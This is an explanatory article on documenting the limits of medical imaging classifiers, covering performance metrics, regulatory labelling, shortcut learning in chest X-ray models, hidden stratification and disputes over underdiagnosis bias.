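# Documenting the known limits of diagnostic imaging classifiers and human oversight

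## What a diagnostic imaging classifier reports, and where its limits are written down

A diagnostic imaging classifier is software that takes a medical image, such as an X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of the retina, and gives it a score or label for the presence of a disease. Hospitals use classifiers to look for breast cancer, bleeding in the brain, broken bones, collapsed lungs and other conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices for sale in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Roughly three quarters of them are for radiology, according to Flanders's slides for an April 2026 workshop, *Medical Imaging*.

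Every classifier works worse on some images than on others, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. A statement of limits is the part of a model's documentation that records where the model performs worse, fails or has not been tested. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop the model's output. The two depend on each other, since a radiologist can hardly guard against an error nobody has described.

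### One mammogram, from scanner to decision

Before anybody sees a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, the X-ray machine's software removes noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye. Companies mostly build classifiers to work on these processed images, because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. The processing differs from clinic to clinic. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected data from 498 machines in the UK and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. Some Siemens machines ran at 80% of the standard dose and others at up to 150%.

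Small changes in images can greatly affect a classifier. Mackenzie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a software upgrade changed image sharpness so slightly that people could hardly see it, yet the classifier began to recall about four times as many cases. The rate returned to normal after the operating point (the score above which the classifier calls an image positive) was reset. This is an example of dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. New scanners, new patients or changes in diagnostic practice can all cause it.

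The classifier also has to be able to process the image. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product on two years of Swiss screening mammograms. They had to leave out 4,256 examinations from a site whose machine was incompatible with the software for most of that time, and another 485 that the software could not process for other reasons. In a clinic, someone has to notice such images and read them.

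The 2021 paper *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes how an older version of Transpara, another commercial product, scores a mammogram. It first evens out differences in brightness between manufacturers' images, and neural networks search for calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions. The software then scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and the whole examination from 1 to 10, based on its most suspicious finding.

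A network may learn a shortcut in training, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as the look of images from one hospital. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) explains that shortcuts are hard to catch because the test data often contain the same false association. The model then performs well on the test data but fails on images from another hospital.

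Transpara used another threshold to select which regions to mark on the radiologist's screen. By default, it marked those that scored above 60, so a region at 59 went unmarked, but clinics could choose a different cut-off. The radiologist looks at the image and the marks and decides whether to call the woman back. The risk at this step is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A false mark can prompt a needless recall, and a missing mark can reassure a radiologist who would otherwise have looked longer.

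### What the performance figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, and lowering it detects more disease but also produces more false alarms.

Blum and colleagues first applied one threshold, a score of 23 out of 100, to all 22,673 mammograms. The classifier flagged 109 of 130 cancers, a sensitivity of 83.8%, with a specificity of 81.8%. It flagged 23.5% of images from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines, and its sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens and 65.7% on Philips. Philips images had lower scores, with a median of 3 against 10 for Siemens, so the same threshold was much stricter for them. Setting a separate threshold for each machine raised sensitivity on Philips to 77.1%. Blum and colleagues still considered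 this poor, and they suggest that some machines may have to be used without the software.

Both measures also depend on the reference standard, the evidence used to mark the classifier's answers right or wrong, and mean little without it. This may be a biopsy, a later scan or the opinion of a panel of radiologists. The Swiss study counted cancers found at screening or within a year, and by that standard radiologists reading in pairs had a sensitivity of 88.5%. A British evaluation of Google's classifier, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for 39 months and put the first radiologist's sensitivity at 43.7%. One reader finds fewer cancers than two, but much of that gap probably comes from the longer follow-up, which gives missed and new cancers more time to appear.

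Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, to describe a classifier without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the scores rank people. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even the sickest patients would then appear to be at low risk. The change would destroy the model's calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the people who get an estimate of 20% have the disease.

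The figure a clinician needs when a flag appears is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on prevalence, the share of all the people tested who have it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the Swiss data, prevalence was 130 in 22,673, or about 0.6%. With the sensitivity and specificity above, PPV is roughly 2.6%, so about 38 of every 39 flags were false alarms. At the same sensitivity and specificity, PPV would be about 54% if prevalence were 20%, the upper end of the range that *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives for abnormal chest X-rays. A PPV from a test set with extra disease cases is therefore of very little use to a screening clinic.

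Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who are free of the disease, makes a classifier look better than it is when the disease is rare. It works out at 99.9% for the Swiss data, but software that never flagged anyone would have reached 99.4%.

Van Calster and colleagues want doctors to set the threshold by weighing harms. With a model for ovarian tumours, performing extensive surgery on everyone above a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one on a real cancer. Blum and colleagues instead chose their Swiss thresholds by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this method because it treats the two as equally important. The Swiss thresholds are fine for comparing machines, but a screening programme shouldn't simply adopt them.

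### Four roles for the software, and the human's part in each

Triage software moves suspicious images up the reading queue. Under the US rule, which FindLaw reproduces, a triage device does not mark any location on the image or remove any case from the queue. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, for example, checks for collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. According to the regulatory file at Innolitics, it sends no alert and only supplies a result for ordering the worklist. The radiologist still reads every image in full, but if the software misses a collapsed lung, the patient waits with the routine cases.

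Software used as a reading aid shows its output while the radiologist is looking at the image. These products usually mark suspect regions, as does the chest X-ray software described in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The radiologist's job is still to search the whole image and judge each mark. In its 2022 guidance on detection software, the FDA offers manufacturers a sample warning against relying solely on the marks.

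"Second reader" has two meanings, and a statement of limits has to make clear which one applies. In FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), it means that the radiologist reads the image unaided, then sees the software's output and may revise the reading. In European breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, it can mean that the software replaces one of them, so most women get one human reading instead of two. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* describes one such arrangement, in which a second radiologist reads the case only if the software and the first radiologist disagree.

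In autonomous use, people act on the software's result without a clinician reading the image. Humans still choose the threshold, decide which patients are eligible, deal with the images the software rejects, and audit samples. Some autonomous use is also called triage. The FDA's guidance on detection software applies "computer-triage" to programs that pick out normal scans which no clinician then needs to read, whereas the US rule on triage software excludes such programs.

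Evidence for a classifier in one role does not fully apply to another, because the tests for each role measure different behaviour. For a second reader in the American sense, the FDA suggests a test in which radiologists read each case alone and then immediately again with the software. For an aid used during reading, it suggests two separate sessions at least four weeks apart, so that the radiologists forget the cases.

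### Known limits, hazards and untested conditions

The FDA uses "labelling" to mean the instructions, warnings and other information that a manufacturer supplies with a device. Its *Device Labeling Guidance #G91-1 (Blue Book Memo)* (1991), non-binding advice that long predates today's classifiers, reserves "contraindication" for situations in which nobody should use the device because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit. Manufacturers list only known hazards as contraindications, and write "None known" if they know of none. A warning describes a serious hazard and what to do about it, and requires reasonable evidence of a link to the device but not proof of cause. A limitation is broader and milder, covering any condition under which the device performs worse than its headline figures suggest. A failure mode describes the condition under which the device fails, the error it makes and the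 consequences.

The slides by Flanders include a good test case, a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. It caught 82.2% of bleeds overall, 74.8% of those no larger than 10 mm and 54.8% of chronic ones. The lower figures are limitations. "A negative result does not rule out a bleed" would be a warning. The failure mode might be that a small bleed scores below the threshold, so the scan isn't moved up the queue and the patient waits. A contraindication would need evidence that the tool does more harm than good for some group, which these figures don't provide.

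The categories overlap in practice. One sample warning in the FDA's 2022 guidance states that the device is ineffective for patients with a certain condition and that clinicians should not use it on them, which is effectively a contraindication.

The difference between a known limit and an untested condition matters more. A limit is known when somebody has measured it, for example by trying the classifier on small bleeds and finding that it did worse, whereas an untested condition has no result at all. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested a similar product on scans from a single CT scanner and left out those blurred by motion. Their results therefore don't show whether the tool works or fails on other scanners or with restless patients. For patient groups without data, the 1991 memo prescribes a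 standard sentence saying that safety and effectiveness in them "have not been established," and puts it under precautions, separate from the known hazards.

Testing can turn a suspected limit into a measured one. A company executive told Blum and colleagues that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has published no details. Clinics with Philips machines therefore had reason to worry about the classifier's performance but no measurement of it. Its sensitivity on Philips images is now estimated at 65.7%, though this is a rough figure based on 35 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.8% to 80.9%. An estimate based on three cancers would be too imprecise to be useful, so a statement of limits should give the number of cases beside each figure.

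### Where the limits are on record, and who reads them

The first place to look for a classifier's limits is its labelling, which is written for the clinicians who use the software and the hospital staff who install it. US rules require the labelling to describe situations in which the device may fail or fall short of its expected performance. This requirement covers triage software, detection aids (FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*, 2020) and diagnosis aids (eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*). All three versions of the requirement include the qualifier "as applicable," which allows a manufacturer to say little.

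The regulator has not necessarily approved every sentence of a device's labelling. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the 1991 memo, a finding of substantial equivalence did not amount to approval of the proposed labelling. Under the 2022 guidance, manufacturers still do not have to submit the final text before clearance.

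The public regulatory summary is a shorter document that describes what the regulator cleared and on what evidence. Its readers include hospital buyers, researchers, and manufacturers looking for a rival device to compare with their own. A model card is a short, structured description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits, mainly for people deciding whether to buy or use the software. Published studies are read by researchers and clinicians who seek them out, and can contain findings that no manufacturer has documented, such as the Philips result.

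A hospital can also log its own software versions, thresholds and errors, and sometimes only the hospital has this information. For example, Flanders reports that a home-built monitoring tool showed a commercial bleed detector getting rapidly worse after more hospitals began using it. But Judy Gichoya, a radiologist who spoke at the same workshop as Flanders, said that the patient's file an official receives when assessing a disability claim contains only the text of the radiology report, with no image, model name or version, or confidence score. Someone who reads that file years later cannot look up the software's limits because the file doesn't show which software was used.

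## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

A chest X-ray contains many clues to its origin. Radiographers place a metal L or R in the frame to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers varies between hospitals. Contrast, cropping and compression also vary with the scanner and archiving software. None of these features is a sign of disease, but if one hospital's patients are much sicker than another's, a classifier can score well by recognising which hospital an image came from.

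### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a chest X-ray classifier would work at hospitals that had supplied none of its training images. They knew of no earlier radiology study that had checked this. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

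Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were labelled with it, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels also differed. Software extracted Mount Sinai's from the written reports, and it counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

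The researchers trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. These are the AUCs on images held back from training:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

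The networks trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each did worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real drop.

The network trained on both hospitals' images scored an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, much higher than on either hospital's images alone. Within each hospital, it was hardly better than the single-hospital networks at telling sick from healthy patients, so most of the gain must have come from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues then ranked the pooled images only by each hospital's average pneumonia rate and got an AUC of 0.861.

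A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal markers helped, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting the disease.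 The researchers noticed the difference only when they inspected the images by eye.

These results show that networks could recognise the hospital and that doing so would help predict pneumonia. To test whether networks used this shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH, 10,000 from Mount Sinai and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The rise on pooled images is solid evidence of a shortcut, but the size of the fall in Indiana is much less certain because it rests on only 39 cases.

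### How a shortcut raises the test score

In an invented example, hospitals A and B each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 400 patients at A and 20 at B have pneumonia. At both hospitals, a lung shadow is visible in 70% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A classifier that uses only the shadow has an AUC of 0.75 at either hospital and on the pooled images.

Sorting the patients by hospital as well as by shadow gives four groups:

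| Group | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, shadow | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| Hospital A, no shadow | 120 | 480 | 20% |
| Hospital B, shadow | 14 | 196 | 7% |
| Hospital B, no shadow | 6 | 784 | 1% |

Training fits a network's scores to the labels as closely as possible, and the scores in the last column of the table fit best here. The network therefore learns to score a patient at hospital A with clear lungs higher than a patient at hospital B with a shadow. In these data that ranking is correct on average, and it raises the pooled AUC from 0.75 to 0.88.

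Developers usually hold back a random share of the images for testing. Those images have the same 40% and 2% pneumonia rates, so the shortcut works on them too and the test AUC is also 0.88. This kind of test can detect a network that has memorised individual patients, but not one that relies on a pattern found throughout the collection. Testing the network on each hospital's images separately would reveal the problem, because the AUC would be 0.75 at both.

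Now suppose the classifier is used at Hospital C, which has two scanners. One produces images that look like A's and the other produces images that look like B's, but patients scanned on either are equally likely to have pneumonia. The classifier still gives higher scores to the A-like images, although the scanner no longer predicts pneumonia. Its AUC falls to 0.625, below that of the simple shadow detector. At a threshold of 10% risk, it would flag every patient from the A-like scanner and nobody from the other.

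### COVID-19 detectors trained on two separate collections

In the invented example, the hospital only partly predicts the disease. Many early COVID-19 datasets were worse, because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. A network could get every answer right without learning anything about the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors to see what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

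Dataset I followed common practice by combining 408 positive X-rays, collected from websites and figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain. However, its negative images came from one hospital and its positive ones from several, over a different period.

Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-back images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images in Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did badly on Dataset I, so using images from a single region hadn't solved the problem. DeGrave and colleagues found the same drop with simpler networks. They also found it when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, which makes it unlikely that the networks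 failed merely because the Spanish cases were harder to see.

The researchers started with saliency maps, which are heatmaps that estimate how much each pixel contributed to the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the L and R markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19.

Next, the researchers trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the markers and the edges of the image. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the new class.

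DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand. In one pair, moving the marker from the positive image onto the negative one multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Moving the negative image's marker onto the positive one divided them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the negative image more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds for the positive image more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, raised the odds about 700-fold.

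The researchers concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from genuine signs of disease. They reasoned that the detectors lost half their performance on outside images, and that some of what remained probably came from shortcuts common to both datasets, such as the patient's position. This is plausible, but nobody measured the share directly.

These detectors probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science department (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed one model, COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.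 This removes the perfect match between source and disease, though prevalence can still differ between hospitals, as it did in the pneumonia study.

### What each test for shortcuts can miss

External validation means testing on data from sites that supplied no training data. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, did this with seven network designs and four large public datasets. One network trained on the Spanish PadChest collection had an AUC of 0.944 on PadChest images, averaged over six labels. On three American datasets, its AUC was 0.814, 0.646 and 0.578. Thresholds transferred even less well. A network trained on NIH images, with thresholds also set on NIH data, flagged almost everyone when tested on images from a Boston hospital, with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1%.

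A drop like this does not prove that a shortcut caused it, since patients and labelling methods also differ between hospitals. A good result at a new hospital does not rule out a shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so external validation might miss a shortcut based on either. A model can also identify a collapsed lung at any hospital from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it.

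The result of a single external test can also depend on chance. Rafferty and Rajan trained two closely related networks on images from Stanford and tested them on PadChest. One had an AUC of 0.590, while the other had 0.880, higher than its score on Stanford images. They attribute failures mainly to the datasets rather than the choice of network, but these two results fit that explanation poorly. They trained each network only once, so chance may explain part of the gap.

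Another test is to train a network to predict the source of each image. Rafferty and Rajan's version told the four public datasets apart almost perfectly. The test's weakness is that it nearly always succeeds. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) used brain MRI scans from six sites and scored site predictions from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Features from a trained model scored 0.948, and features from an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.956. Even the raw scan, shrunk to a 12 × 12 × 12 grid, scored 0.95. The test therefore shows that the images contain a clue to their source, but not that a particular classifier relies on it. Zech and colleagues' experiment with prevalence is better evidence of reliance, but it requires retraining the model, which a hospital that buys a finished product can't do.

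A narrower version tests for one suspected shortcut at a time, so it can't find shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect only one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

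Masking or altering part of an image tests the classifier's behaviour more directly, because it measures whether the score changes. But someone still has to guess which part to alter. Covering the L and R markers would have left most of the regions that identified NIH untouched. An edit can also change the score because the result looks unnatural, so DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swaps with random patches.

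Heatmaps can suggest what to alter, but they are weak evidence by themselves. They show where the influential pixels are, but not why those pixels mattered. A bright patch over the lungs might reflect pneumonia or the scanner's texture, and a shortcut such as overall contrast has no particular location. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* cites work showing that some heatmap methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, so they may produce a similar picture whatever the network has learned. A few well-chosen examples can also mislead. Janizek warned in the Allen School's article that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with its problems becoming visible only over many.

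### Newer and larger models

Many recent systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and then adapted to many tasks. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that more training data does not necessarily remove shortcuts. In the two-hospital example, the network would learn the same shortcut from ten times as many patients if each hospital's pneumonia rate stayed the same.

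Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, tested two chest X-ray foundation models and two conventional ones. They used an image generator to add a single disease to a normal X-ray and checked the scores for other diseases, which shifted in all four models. In Ark+, the foundation model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned, in part, that patients with one abnormality tend to have others.

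However, the generator often enlarged the heart when it was used to add a different disease. This happened in 35% to 50% of images for most of the diseases, so some of the higher scores for an enlarged heart were correct. Training a new model on a mixture of real and edited images reduced the effect and improved AUC on most tests. But each edited image had only one added disease, and the new model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

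Similar evidence comes from pathology, where models read microscope images of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested whether a foundation model's numerical summary of an image revealed which medical centre the image came from. According to *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), all ten models tested encoded the centre strongly, and their errors were linked to similarities between images from the same centre. Later work extended the finding to 20 models and 34 centres. The link to errors matters because Rahbar's results mean that recognising the centre does not by itself show that a model is flawed.

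The evidence is weaker for MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports good AUCs, poor calibration and patterns in the network's confidence that resembled those of known shortcuts. But one comparison had only four cases of collapsed lung from one make of scanner, and three of the five images the researchers inspected had wrong labels for chest drains.

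Models that answer written questions about an X-ray can fail in a more basic way, by not using the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each question the same and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. Three other models did use the image, but when the new X-ray had the opposite label, they left about half of their previously correct answers unchanged.

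A text-only model that was given no X-rays answered 55.3% of all the questions correctly, a higher score than two of the models that were given them. It scored 91.8% on a set in which every finding was present, because it nearly always answered yes. All the systems in this study have publicly available weights, so the results don't show how closed commercial products behave.

When one X-ray is swapped for another, the new image may differ in more than the disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore matched the direction of the X-ray beam in its swaps. Lotfinia and colleagues did not, but their main categories stayed the same when they looked only at questions where the directions happened to match.

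### What to put in the statement of limits

The most useful entry is a table showing how many images with and without the disease each site supplied for training and for testing. It would have immediately revealed the problem with the COVID-19 datasets. Given what happened at Mount Sinai, the same counts are needed for each scanner and department within a hospital. Rafferty and Rajan also want dataset documentation to cover scanner types, imaging protocols, image processing, known artefacts and the method used to produce the labels.

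Developers should report performance separately for each site, next to any pooled figure. If prevalence differs between sites, they should also report the AUC obtained by ranking patients by site alone. For the pneumonia network trained on both hospitals, the entry would list 0.931 on pooled images, 0.861 from the hospital's identity alone, 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH, and 0.815 in Indiana, based on 39 cases. A buyer who saw only the pooled figure would expect much better performance than the network achieved at any single site.

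External results should include sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the product will actually use, fixed before the test.

The statement should also list the shortcuts the developer tested for and describe how the test worked and how far the scores moved. "No shortcuts found" is too vague, because the developer could have run a thorough set of image edits or glanced at a few heatmaps.

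## Missed disease hidden by good average accuracy

A classifier can perform well at every hospital and still miss a particular kind of patient. Doctors often use one name for conditions that look different on a scan. Lung cancer, for example, may be solid or hazy, and lie near the centre of the lung or at its edge. A developer who labels all of these "lung cancer" gets a single sensitivity figure that mostly reflects the most common kinds.

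In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this problem hidden stratification. The data contain unlabelled subtypes, and a classifier may do badly on one of them with hardly any effect on its average accuracy.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the space around it. A chest drain, the tube that lets the air out, is easy to see on any later X-ray.

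Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a neural network trained on the NIH's public X-rays. A radiologist on the team reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the cases of collapsed lung (pneumothorax) it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain and found one in about 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. At a threshold with 50% specificity, it missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without.

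The untreated cases matter most because they are the ones the software could help with. These patients may be undiagnosed, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is at almost no further risk from the pneumothorax. If used for triage, this network would tend to move treated patients up the queue and leave some untreated ones waiting. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worry that a regulator could authorise such a product based on its overall result, since the test images reflect the usual mix of patients with the diagnosis.

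The drain may not explain the whole difference. Small untreated pneumothoraces are faint, and radiologists often miss them too, so a network that ignored drains might still do worse on these cases.

Classifiers can avoid this problem, at least for pneumothorax. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial classifier trained to detect up to 124 findings. Its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 and was not meaningfully lower in any subgroup they checked, including those defined by chest drains. They counted an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant.

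### Three ways to look for hidden subtypes

The most direct method is to list the subtypes in advance and label them in the test data. The 2020 study did this for a hip-fracture network with an almost perfect AUC of 0.994. At its chosen threshold, the network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. The AUCs for these subtypes did not differ significantly from the overall figure, so a table of AUCs by subtype would have hidden the problem. The method takes a lot of expert time and cannot find problems in subtypes left off the list.

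Another method is to look through the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. This can reveal unexpected subtypes, but someone has to notice the pattern, and a rare subtype may produce too few errors to stand out.

Software can also search for groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and compared error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. The same technique failed on X-rays of arms and legs. The network did badly there on degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.91 overall. Joint disease was the most common of the three subtypes they had labelled, so a hidden subtype isn't always rare. The labels were probably part of the problem, because only 60% of the joint disease cases were labelled "abnormal".

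*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so its internal features may not separate the images that cause errors. Sorting cases by the hospital's records can also fail, because the records may not contain the characteristic that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises this problem for training methods meant to protect the worst-performing group, most of which need someone to define the groups first.

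### Underdiagnosis by age, sex, race and insurance

Hospitals usually record a patient's age and sex. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used such records to study which patients a classifier wrongly labels as healthy in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained separate networks on 371,858 X-rays from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), 223,648 from Stanford (CheXpert) and 112,120 from NIH, and others on all three collections combined.

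The networks could give an X-ray the label "no finding", meaning no disease. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients who received this label:

Underdiagnosis rate in a group = P(network predicts "no finding" | patient has a disease and belongs to the group)

They used the same threshold for all patients. In the Boston data, the rate was higher for female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for instance, had a higher rate than white women.

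The results for race and insurance come from one hospital, because only the Boston collection recorded them, and only for intensive care patients. The Stanford networks also underdiagnosed women and younger patients more often. But at NIH, the highest underdiagnosis rates were for men and for patients over 80. The researchers suggest that small numbers may partly explain this. The NIH hospital is also unusual in admitting only people with illnesses it is studying.

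In later work on the Boston images, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained similar networks and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024).

### The dispute over what causes the gaps

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the 2021 experiment could not show whether the networks were biased. Part of their objection was that the share of patients labelled "no finding" varied with age. In the Stanford data, 9% of Black women over 40 had this label, compared with 21% of those under 40. For white women the figures were 7% and 15%. A network can learn that younger patients are more often healthy and give them higher "no finding" scores. A single threshold for all patients then misclassifies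 more of the ill younger patients as healthy.

They also questioned the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. When other researchers checked the Stanford labels against radiologists' own annotations, the "no finding" label had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of only 0.76 out of 1. Such random errors are especially troublesome in small groups.

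Systematic errors are worse. Suppose doctors often overlook disease in young women and record their X-rays as normal. The test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, so a network that copies the doctors will match those labels and look fair, while one that correctly finds the disease will be marked wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that the test can make a fair network look biased, or the reverse. Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) objected separately, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, that other differences between the patients might explain the apparent bias.

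Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a formal reply in 2022, but they had already anticipated some of the criticism in their original paper. They noted that groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Random label noise should increase both kinds of error, so they took this as evidence that the networks were specifically biased toward classifying these patients as healthy. The argument works against random noise but not against the prevalence explanation, because a single threshold applied to groups with different rates of disease would also produce more of one error and less of the other.

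They argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when prevalence differs between groups, because an ill patient who is wrongly labelled healthy loses out whether or not most people of the same age are well. But they also found that, among patients labelled "no finding", women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people. So the groups with higher underdiagnosis rates do better on the measure that matters to someone who has just received a "no finding" result, which is the chance that the result is wrong. When disease rates differ, no imperfect classifier can equalise the underdiagnosis rate, this chance and the false alarm rate all at once.

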